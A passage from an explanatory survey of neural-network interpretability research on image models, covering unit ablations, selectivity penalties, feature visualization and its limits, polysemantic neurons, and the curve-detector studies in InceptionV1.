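The 2020 study tested the causal role of units in a generator trained on pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of its fourth layer by how well they matched trees, and switched off the top 20. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. The generator had evidently computed more of the buildings than the original pictures showed.

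Researchers also switched units on. When they forced the 20 units that best matched doors to a high activation at one spot, a door appeared there, with a size and style that suited the building. The same change worked well on top of an existing window but almost never produced a door in a tree or in the sky. The door units therefore help cause doors, but the result also depends on the surroundings, because later layers combine the units' activations with those around them.

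Switching off the 20 best tree units left almost half of the tree area, so other units must also produce trees. Similarly, large windows in the kitchen generator did not depend on unit 314 alone. A cut-off on that unit's activation correctly predicted whether a picture would have a large window 78.2 per cent of the time, but the generator often drew large windows while the unit was inactive.

### Training networks to be less selective

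Ablation has limits even when accuracy is measured per class. A network trained with a unit comes to depend on it, so removing the unit shows what the finished network relies on, but not whether a network needs such units to work well. If several units carry the same information, removing one may do no harm, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made both points in *Selectivity considered harmful*, and instead trained networks from the start to have more or less class selectivity.

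Ordinary training lowers an error, the quantity −Σ y_c · log(ŷ_c), where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Leavitt and Morcos added a term:

error = −Σ y_c · log(ŷ_c) − α · μ_SI

Here μ_SI is the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α makes selective units raise the error, so training discourages selectivity, and a positive α has the opposite effect.

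They trained a ResNet with 18 layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, 20 times for each setting. With α = 0, accuracy was 51.57 per cent and mean selectivity was 0.35. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with α = 0. Accuracy fell at more negative values of α. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25 per cent.

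On CIFAR-10, a similar network could lose about 95 per cent of its selectivity while its accuracy fell by around 2 points. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good classification. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they suggest that class selectivity may mislead anyone who wants to understand how networks work.

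The network could have kept its selectivity despite the penalty by moving it from single units to mixtures of units, as in a rotation. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixture with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had mostly lost the selectivity rather than moved it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. This exception matters because Network Dissection finds most object detectors in the last convolutional layers.

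The experiment is good evidence that a network doesn't need one unit per class. It is much weaker evidence about units for lamps and wheels, which were not classes. In a dataset where many classes have wheels, a penalty on class selectivity would have little effect on a wheel unit that responds equally to cars, lorries and bicycles. And even if a network can do without selective units when training discourages them, a network trained without that penalty may still depend on the ones it develops, as the ski resort results suggest.

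Later work also complicates the claim that selectivity is unnecessary. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), class-selective units matter for learning during the first passes through the training images. Leavitt and Morcos had mostly kept their penalty at the same strength throughout training, which would not reveal such an effect.

### Several units for one concept

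Unlike these ablations, which test units, *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) started from concepts. For each concept, it trained one weight for every filter in a layer and used the weights to combine the filters' activation maps into a single map. Network Dissection is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts need several filters, and that a filter often helps to represent several concepts. They recommended 16 filters for objects, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses that number when it compares its own method with theirs.

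A trained mixture can always do at least as well as the best single unit on its training pictures, because a single unit is itself one possible mixture. The informative part is therefore how many filters the mixture needs. Net2Vec's result fits well with the earlier finding of Agrawal and colleagues that a median of 40 filters is needed for nearly full performance on an object, and with the church generator still drawing trees without its best tree units. It doesn't conflict with the rotation experiment, because single units match concepts better than random mixtures do but less well than well-chosen mixtures.

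A program that gives each unit only its highest-scoring name will hide some of what the unit does if the unit helps to represent several concepts. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found such units in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). Unit 225 responded to both horses and dogs, and unit 759 to both jets and white ellipsoids. They described these as generalisations of a concept. That description fits horses and dogs, which are both four-legged animals, but it fits other units in the same network less well.

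## The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, 2017

Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave it as an example of units that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call the unit 4e:55 and add cat legs to the list. They reject the idea that it detects something cats and cars have in common, such as the slight resemblance between eyes and headlights, because pictures computed for the unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers make such pictures.

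### Computing a picture for a unit

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, computes an image that makes a chosen unit fire as strongly as possible. It uses back-propagation, as training does, but training changes the weights while feature visualization keeps them fixed and changes the picture. The procedure starts from an image x of random noise. It computes ∂a/∂x, the rate at which the unit's activation a rises as each pixel gets brighter, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

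x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η is a small step size. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 such steps.

The vertical-edge filter from the first section is a simple example. Its weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right, and the gradient for each pixel equals its weight. Every step therefore darkens the left column, brightens the right one and leaves the middle unchanged. If pixels can range from 0 to 9, the left column ends at 0 and the right at 9, which gives a total of 27 and an activation of 23 after the bias of −4. The result is a sharp edge with random greys down the middle, where the weights are 0. If the starting noise gives a total below the threshold, ReLU outputs zero and the gradient is zero, so it is safer to maximise the total before ReLU.

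For a unit in layer 4e, whose weights nobody can read so directly, the computer calculates the gradient in the same way.

A computed picture can also separate what excites a unit from what appears alongside it in photographs. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah discussed unit 409 in layer 4b, for which the most exciting photographs show dog heads. These photographs would look the same if the unit responded only to snouts, or to a kind of fur found on heads. The computed picture has a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as in a head, which supports calling the unit a "dog head detector".

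### From handwritten digits to InceptionV1

The method goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), in which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues studied networks with up to three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits or small patches of photographs. After each step, they rescaled the image so that its overall size, or norm, matched the average of the training images. Otherwise the procedure could raise the activation indefinitely by enlarging the pixel values. They started from nine random images for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. To their surprise, each unit seemed to have a single peak, and they concluded that showing this peak characterises a unit well. Unit 4e:55, in a much larger network, is a counterexample because it responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

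Le and colleagues used the method on their face neuron in 2012. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus instead used a "deconvolutional network", which approximately reconstructs each layer's input from its output and so traces a unit's activation back to the pixels of a particular photograph. The same year, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied Erhan's approach to the outputs of an image classifier in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, producing an image for each category.

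With large classifiers, plain gradient steps fill the image with fine noise that strongly activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time, which put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. The noise also seems closely related to the invisible changes that can make a network classify a ski resort as a bedroom.

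Researchers therefore hold these patterns back with regularization. Instead of the activation alone, they maximise

a(x) − R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. One common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This suppresses speckle, but it also discourages real edges. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect.

Another approach, which needs no explicit penalty, shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it still excites the unit after these changes. A third approach restricts the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

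Yosinski and colleagues combined several new regularization methods in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) and released a tool for generating pictures that strongly activate units in any layer. For their 2017 pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied mainly on random transformations, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and resizing it by up to 5 per cent. They also optimized the pictures in a different coordinate system, in which coarse and fine patterns count equally and the colours are uncorrelated. This made the pictures much clearer, although they did not know whether it only speeds up the optimization or also changes the final picture.

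The choice of regularization affects the picture. Without any, the result shows what excites the unit but doesn't resemble the images the network normally processes. Very strong regularization makes the method equivalent to searching through photographs, where it is again hard to tell which features excite the unit and which just appear alongside them.

### A second meaning that one picture hides

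Gradient ascent moves an image towards one peak in a unit's activation. Suppose a perfect cat face gives a unit an activation of 10 and a perfect car front gives it 8. A search that ends at the cat face doesn't show that the unit also responds to car fronts. If the search maximises activation over the unit's whole map, it may also combine parts of both in one confusing image.

A single computed picture can mislead even when a unit has only one meaning. The first picture computed for unit 143 in layer 4a had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then computed several pictures at once and optimised them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar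 to dog fur.

They rewarded difference by adding a diversity term to the quantity they maximised. For each picture, they multiplied the activations of every pair of units i and j in a layer at each position and added up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

The table of numbers G records which units are active together, wherever in the picture that happens. The diversity term is

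C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

where a and b are two of the pictures, and the cosine is 1 if their tables have the same proportions. Pictures that repeat one another lower C, so the search does better if it spreads out over different things that excite the unit. For 4e:55, it produced cats, foxes and cars.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the diversity term also sometimes forced differences unrelated to the unit, such as added eyes, and that it did not cleanly separate kinds of ball for a unit that responds to balls.

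Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had instead used photographs to choose where the search begins. For each output unit of a network much like AlexNet, they took the roughly 1,300 training pictures of its category and recorded each picture's 4,096 activations in the second fully connected layer. They reduced these to two numbers per picture, sorted the pictures into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster. Each blurry average replaced random noise as the starting point for one search.

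For the "grocery store" unit, the method produced separate pictures of rows of fruit, a cashier and a shopfront. For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 pictures, out of 50,000, that activated it most. They found that units in every layer responded to several kinds of picture, and that units in higher layers responded to more kinds. They compared these units to the Halle Berry neuron.

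The clusters depend on the photographs and on the researchers' choice of ten. The procedure returns ten pictures even for a unit that responds to only one thing, and a search that starts from a blurry shopfront will tend to end with a shopfront. The method is good at revealing things a unit responds to that a single picture misses, but the number of pictures is a poor guide to how many different things the unit responds to.

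### Polysemantic neurons

Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The "grocery store" unit isn't polysemantic, because fruit displays and shopfronts both belong to grocery stores. Neither is a unit that responds to dog heads facing left or right. The definition depends on someone's judgement of what is unrelated, much as a claim about grandmother cells depends on someone's list of things, but few people would say that cat faces and car fronts are related.

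Unit 4e:55 fits the idea of one cell for one thing less well than the 2014 lamp units do. Each lamp unit responds to only some lamps, but its activation is still evidence of a lamp. Activation in 4e:55 could mean a cat or a car, and an observer would need other units to tell which. Bowers argues that a threshold screens out weak responses, but no threshold can separate cats from cars if the unit responds to both about equally.

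Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to trace how units are built from earlier ones. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the connection between them could serve any of 25 pairings of meanings. A positive connection might exist because whiskers help to identify cats, because headlights help to identify lorries, or for both reasons. The pairings can't be examined separately because they all share the same weights.

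In his talk, Olah said that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", nearly all of them in InceptionV1. He said it was still an open question how common polysemantic neurons are, meaning neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues suspect that networks combine features in this way to fit more of them into a limited number of neurons. They based this idea on a car detector in InceptionV1.

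### Testing the pictures on people

Until 2020, the main evidence that these pictures explain anything was that researchers found them convincing. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much people learn from them. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1; the other excited it very weakly. To help, the screen also showed reference images for the same unit, which were either generated with the 2017 method or chosen from real photographs. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and without reference images, participants did little better.

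| Reference images | Correct with computed pictures | Correct with photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, 10 people: nine that excite the unit most, nine that excite it least | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, 23 people: the same display | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: only one image that excites the unit | 65% | 73% |

The computed pictures helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. People who knew about image networks did no better than those who didn't. Participants did only slightly better on units hand-picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published pictures are unrepresentative.

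The comparison may favour photographs, because the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably answer that people want to understand how networks handle photographs. They also made the task as easy as they could by using test pictures from the two extremes of each unit's range.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested the claim that feature visualization, which uses computed pictures, shows what causes a unit to activate better than photographs do. Participants predicted how covering a patch of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68 per cent of the time with computed pictures and 60 per cent without any help. Other aids, such as photographs that excite the unit, did about as well as the computed pictures. This is weak support for the method's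 main claimed advantage over photographs, though the computed pictures did help somewhat.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then asked whether larger and newer networks have more readable units. This seemed possible because a network with more units might mix fewer meanings in each. They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to one with 89 million, and included some trained on 400 million pictures instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million. For each network, 63 online workers did Borowski's task on 84 randomly chosen units, with 30 people judging each unit.

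With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for all nine networks. They scored no higher for any of the newer networks than for InceptionV1, and slightly lower for the two newest designs. For every network tested with both, people scored higher with photographs than with computed pictures. Scores with computed pictures improved for a ResNet trained to resist tiny malicious changes to its input, but were still lower than with photographs.

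Scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder. For two networks, they chose test pictures from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and kept the same reference pictures. Accuracy with computed pictures fell close to 50 per cent. People who had learned what activates a unit most could hardly tell what activates it a little less. Agrawal and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2014.

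A high score in this task doesn't mean that a unit has one meaning, either, because the study measures whether people can predict the unit's response. Someone who sees both cats and cars among the references for 4e:55 can correctly pick a test picture of a car.

### Pictures unrelated to what a unit does

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's computed picture can have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. They took two output units of InceptionV1, one for feathers (F) and one for doughnuts (D), and trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualization. They then added three units, which work as follows, with k a very large number:

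B = ReLU(D − k·E)
C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. The new unit therefore responds to feathers and not to doughnuts. For an image made by feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The search follows the gradient of the doughnut unit and produces an image of a doughnut. With k = 1,000, a photograph with D = 2 and F = 20 gives A = 20, and a noise image with the same D and F gives A = 2.

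Geirhos and colleagues repeated this for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit showed the picture of a different one. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent, because the classifier was right 99.49 per cent of the time. In another version, the pictures showed the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy. It adds units that stay inactive for photographs and become active only at the extreme activations that feature visualization reaches.

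These are deliberate tricks by someone who can change the network, and nobody suspects that InceptionV1 contains such circuits. They matter for proposals to have outside auditors inspect a company's network this way. For ordinary networks, a check on unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues computed a picture for each category's output unit, passed it through the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is that between photographs of different categories.

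Through the first two thirds of the layers, the computed pictures scored close to 0, meaning that a computed cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes do. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes photographs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a test of output units alone. The test can't be applied in this form to a hidden unit such as 4e:55, because nobody knows in advance which photographs should count as the same category.

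Geirhos and colleagues end with a mathematical argument. They treat a unit as a function f and suppose that feature visualization works perfectly, so that a researcher knows the images with the highest and lowest activation and both values. They prove that this isn't enough to predict f(x) for other images, or even to say whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum, unless the researcher already knows a great deal about f. For example, a unit that responds only to cats can have the same best image as one that also responds, slightly less strongly, to cars. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the pictures are right, but it doesn't establish how often they are right in practice, and Borowski's 82 per cent shows that they carry some information.

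Olah and colleagues had never recommended using computed pictures alone. According to *Zoom In*, a computed picture shows that a feature causes the unit to fire, since the procedure added everything in the picture for that purpose, while photographs show what the unit responds to in practice and can reveal a second meaning. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining the two, and using computed pictures to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm them. They add that someone who controls the network can also manipulate which photographs excite a unit. The combination works for 4e:55 because photographs of both cats and cars turn up. It would fail if the second meaning produced only moderate activations and the researcher looked only at the photographs that excite the unit most.

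### Clearer pictures and split units, 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs that excite a unit, then adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as the photographs' activations. It does not maximise the unit's activation. It gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit, so that grass behind an animal's ear doesn't end up in the picture of an ear unit.

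When pictures made to represent ResNet-50's output categories were run back through the network, it chose the intended category for 21 per cent of those made with the 2017 method and 99.9 per cent of VITAL's. In a separate test, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures of hidden units as much closer to the photographs that excite those units than pictures made with a leading earlier method. VITAL's pictures are easier to read, but they depend on which photographs the researcher starts from, which moves the method towards the photograph end of the range.

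Others have tried to split polysemantic units. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied a unit that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, unit 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. Its computed picture mixes the two. For each category, they measured how much every unit in the previous layer contributes to unit 1660. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean that the same earlier units drive both responses. They counted a unit as polysemantic if this figure was below 0.5.

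This partly answers the suspicion that a mixed unit detects some hidden resemblance. If clocks and cauliflowers excited the unit through a shared feature, the same earlier units should be responsible for both. A similarity of 0.47 suggests that the earlier units are mostly different, though some may overlap, and the researchers chose the cut-off themselves.

Hesse and colleagues then replaced the unit with two copies and removed from each the connections that mainly serve the other category. They added a third unit to correct for connections that both copies kept, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Averaged over all the polysemantic units they found in that layer, the first copy had 114 per cent of the original activation on pictures of its own category and −9 per cent on pictures of the other. The second copy had 125 and −21 per cent. Pictures computed for the two copies of unit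 1660 mostly separated clocks from cauliflowers, though faint traces of cauliflower remained in the clock picture.

This method needs category labels and handles two meanings at a time. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, dropped both restrictions. They take the image regions that excite a unit most, work out how much each earlier unit contributed in each case, and group the cases by their contributions, letting the data determine the number of groups. Each group gets its own subunit. If W is the original unit's weight from one earlier unit, the subunits' weights w₁, w₂ and so on satisfy

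w₁ + w₂ + … = W

so adding up the subunits gives back the original total exactly. In DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, they split a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans into subunits that each respond more consistently to one of these. Sparse autoencoders, a more common way to separate mixed meanings, train an additional network to re-express a layer's activations as a few active features from a long list, and that only approximates the original.

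The grouping uses only a unit's strongest responses, so it can miss a meaning that produces moderate activations. The rest of DINOv2 still receives only the sum of the subunits, so later layers must rely on other units to tell a dog from a violin.

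## Curve detectors in InceptionV1, 2020

Most claims that a unit detects something rest on one or two kinds of evidence, such as the photographs that activate the unit most or an image generated to activate it. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI used every method they had to study ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and edges. The work took months, though they had expected it to take a week.

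"Curve Detectors" studies curves because they lie between edges, which nearly everyone accepts that first-layer units detect, and objects such as ears or cars, which many researchers doubt that later units detect. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could test the units on shapes made for the purpose. The units are only a few layers from the pixels, so their inputs can be traced all the way back. Network Dissection is little use at this depth because it tends to name such units after objects they weakly match. For example, it labelled unit 372 of layer 3b a cat detector, when the unit seems to respond to whiskers pointing left.

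*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, reports that the ten units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. They respond slightly more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour or if short lines stick out from it at right angles. Nobody has settled why the short lines help. They may match the spokes of wheels or the marks on a clock face, or they may be a side effect of how the network builds the units. Units that respond to whole circles, spirals, sharp corners or straight lines don't count as curve detectors.

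### Four claims and seven kinds of evidence

The team noticed that people who disagree about whether a unit detects curves are often arguing over different claims, and separated four of them. Causality means that the curve itself makes the unit fire, not something that tends to appear with curves. Generality means that the unit fires for a wide range of curves, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the unit does not also detect something unrelated, unlike the unit that fires for both cat faces and car fronts. The family claim is that the units together cover every angle.

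*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for these claims. Each leaves something open.

| Evidence | Finding | What it can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computed pictures | They always show curves, even when the procedure rewards variety | A second meaning that excites the unit less strongly |
| Photographs | Strong activations come from curves at the expected angle, moderate ones from imperfect curves | Something that often appears alongside curves |
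| Drawn curves | The units fire near the expected angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | Responses to shapes that nobody thought to draw |
| Rotated photographs | As a photograph turns, one unit stops firing and the next one starts | A shared preference for some other property that turns with the picture |
| Weights from earlier units | They amount to a readable method for finding curves | Effects of the many small weights that nobody has explained |
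| Use by later units | Units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature draw on the curve units | Other uses elsewhere in the network |
| Weights set by hand | A network built to the same plan behaves much like the original | Extra things that only the original does |

The methods partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A computed picture shows only what excites a unit most, while the photographs also test its other responses. Photographs can mislead when two things occur together, but drawn curves contain only the curve. The last three kinds of evidence are less independent than they look, because a researcher can interpret the weights only after correctly identifying what the earlier units detect. Olah and colleagues conclude that curves make the units fire, and that anything else that does so must be rare or have a weaker effect.

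### Unit 379 on ordinary photographs

The team used one unit, 3b:379, for the experiments that needed a lot of manual work. It fires for about 11 per cent of ImageNet photograph crops the size of its receptive field. Its activation before the ReLU averages about −200, so it is usually well below the threshold for firing.

They then sampled pieces from the whole range of totals, which avoids the fault that Agrawal and colleagues had found in studies of the top few pictures. The highest totals came from curves like the one in the computed picture. Weakly positive totals came from flawed curves, such as ones too flat or slightly turned. Totals near zero came from straight lines, pictures without any arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off the unit's angle. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

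Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most show clocks, which seem to excite the unit because they have round rims. To check whether it was a clock detector, the team calculated how much each unit in the previous layer, 3a, contributed to each activation. A unit's contribution is its activation times its weight, which is added to the total before ReLU. For each photograph, the team then computed a picture that would excite the units with the largest contributions, whether positive or negative. These pictures showed the curved lines in the photographs.

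Cammarata also labelled more than 800 pieces by hand without seeing their activations. The sample had equal numbers from each band of activation, and he sorted the pieces into four groups: curves at the unit's angle, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The groups differed clearly in activation. But many pieces he had marked as unrelated did excite the unit, and for many of these, the pictures of the contributions showed faint curves he had missed. The team suggested that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person does. Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages of curves after looking at hundreds of them.

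That last step is open to doubt. The earlier units with the largest weights into 3b:379 are mostly detectors for lines and small curves, so a picture of their contributions is likely to look curved even if those units are responding to noise. A better check would have been to have a second labeller look at the disputed pieces, mixed with others that did not excite the unit.

### Why there is no precision-recall curve

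Activations of 3b:379 become exponentially less common as they get larger, so strong ones are extremely rare, as they should be if clear curves are rare in photographs. Nearly all the pieces excite the unit weakly or not at all. This group is so large that it also seems to contain most of the pieces that count as curves. The team gave this as its reason for not publishing a precision-recall curve, since recall would depend almost entirely on the labels in this group, and those labels contain errors.

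A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 pieces excite a unit strongly, and 90 of these are curves. The labeller looks at 100 of the other 99,900 and marks one doubtful piece as a curve. That label adds 999 curves to the estimated total, so the estimated recall is 90/(90 + 999), or about 8 per cent. If only 0.2 per cent of the 99,900 are actually curves, the true recall is about 31 per cent, almost four times the estimate.

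This is a good reason not to print a single recall figure from 800 labels, but the team could still have estimated recall by labelling many more pieces from the quiet range, using several people to estimate the error rate, and giving a range of values. Precision doesn't have the same problem, and the published breakdown of labels by activation shows roughly how it changes with the unit's activation. But in 2014 Agrawal and colleagues required a grandmother cell to have both high precision and high recall, and the 2020 study doesn't show whether 3b:379 fires for most of the curves it should detect.

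The team used a different measure that weights each activation by its size. Suppose a unit gives 50 for 9 per cent of pieces and 500 for 0.5 per cent. The weak activations contribute 50 × 0.09 = 4.5 to its average output and the strong ones 500 × 0.005 = 2.5, so strong activations make up over a third of the total although they are eighteen times rarer. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the output of 3b:379. The measure suits a layer that adds up activations, and it is conservative where a later pooling step keeps only the largest.

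The remaining 45 per cent came from pieces that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated or as curves at the wrong angle. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy pictures that make the unit misfire. These surely explain some of it, but 55 per cent is modest support for purity, particularly since the group of imperfect curves is broad. The computed pictures are better evidence, because they never showed anything except curves.

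### Drawn curves and tuning curves

The researchers drew the test pictures themselves, which let them control angle and radius, properties that photographs don't come labelled with. Neuroscientists also use drawn images, for instance to study cells in area V4 of the monkey's visual cortex. Simple drawn curves raised the units' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference, which supports the claim that the units respond to curves in general.

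The units respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and a tight curve excites a unit over a wider range of angles than a gentle one. This makes sense because a tight curve turns through more directions within the unit's field, and a full circle contains every direction. A straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, excites a unit slightly within a narrow range of angles.

To test whether the units respond to any shape at roughly the right angle, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. A corner excited a unit when one of its lines ran along the curve that the unit detects, and excited it more when the whole corner approximated that curve. The unit's response grew with each step as the researchers rounded the corner. The response therefore decreases gradually from curves to corners and lines, and the researcher has to choose which shapes count as curves.

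In the same drawings, changes to the angle or radius that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers varied only these two properties, so some other changes to the pixels probably have much larger effects. A unit that reaches 24 standard deviations on a clean drawing can lose several and still fire strongly, but its response to a faint curve in a photograph might disappear. The detectors therefore generalise across broad changes, such as those in colour and radius, but not across every small one.

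Drawings can also fail to show what a unit detects. Unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the team preferred to call it a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

To test the family claim, the team took photographs that excite one unit, rotated them, and recorded all ten units at each angle. Each unit's tuning curve, a plot of its activation against a property of the stimulus (here its angle), is a bell-shaped bump around the unit's own angle. As one unit's activation falls, its neighbour's rises. But tests with drawn curves showed two large gaps and some smaller ones between the bumps, where none of the ten units responds much. The team reported that "double curve" detectors, other units in 3b that respond to curves at two quite different angles,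 help to fill the gaps.

### How earlier units make a curve detector

Layer 3a, just before 3b, has smaller and cruder curve detectors. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from one of these to a 3b unit with the same angle. The weights form a 5 by 5 grid, and the positive ones lie along a curve with the shape that the 3b unit detects. At each point of this large curve, the 3b unit thus gets input from a small curve detector tangent to it. The weights from small detectors with the opposite angle are arranged the same way but are negative. If the angles differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the small curve fits the large one better.

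In a simplified example, a unit has inputs from three points along an arch. At each point, its weight is 1 for small arch detectors and −1 for small detectors of upside-down arches, and the unit's bias is −10.

| Picture | Small arch detectors, at each point | Upside-down detectors, at each point | Total | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arch | 8 | 1 | 24 − 3 − 10 = 11 | 11 |
| Upside-down arch | 1 | 8 | 3 − 24 − 10 = −31 | 0 |
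| Straight line | 3 | 3 | 9 − 9 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The small detectors all respond a little to the wrong things, and combining them cancels these responses out. The real 3b units still respond slightly to straight edges, probably because line detectors in the previous layer excite them too. The curve detectors in 3a respond weakly to curves 180 degrees away from their own angle, but those in 3b don't, and the negative weights are a likely reason.

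The positive and negative weights between curve detectors also rotate with the detectors' angle. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights between four small and four large curve detectors, each set spaced 90 degrees apart. Each large detector gets positive weights from the small detector at the same angle and negative weights from the one at the opposite angle. The researchers chose these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so the other curve detectors are presumably messier.

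A layer is equivariant if changing the picture has the same effect as rearranging the units:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

With ten curve detectors spaced 36 degrees apart, rotating a curve by 36 degrees would shift the list of their activations at one position by one place, for example from (0, 0, 9, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 9, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Anyone who understands one unit in such a family understands the rest, which greatly reduces the work of studying them. Real units follow this pattern only approximately. Some angles have no unit, and a unit may have connections that its neighbours lack, so a researcher who assumes perfect symmetry can miss exceptions.

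As a check, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the units had to come in sixteen rotated copies. It classified pictures very badly because nobody had tuned it, but its 3b layer developed families of curve detectors, boundary detectors and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. The researchers count this as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed rotated families of some kind, so the informative result is that the network again learned curves.

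### A curve detector built by hand

To show that they had understood the method, the researchers set the roughly 50,000 weights of a new network themselves, without copying the originals. Olah described this in his talk as reimplementing hundreds of neurons over five layers, using a small Python program to fill in the weights. The first layer has edge filters, later layers combine these into lines and small curves, and the last layer combines lines and small curves into full curve detectors.

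In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-built detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves and found similar activations across a range of radii and angles. Unlike the natural detectors, the hand-built ones can't cope with changes in colour and texture, so their design leaves out whatever the trained network does to ignore those changes.

The working hand-built curve detectors are unusually strong evidence that the plan works. Researchers can find a plausible explanation for almost any set of weights, but a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce working detectors. This evidence doesn't show that the plan describes everything the original units do, because an original unit with a second, rare function would still respond to drawn curves like the hand-built one.

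### The missing orientations

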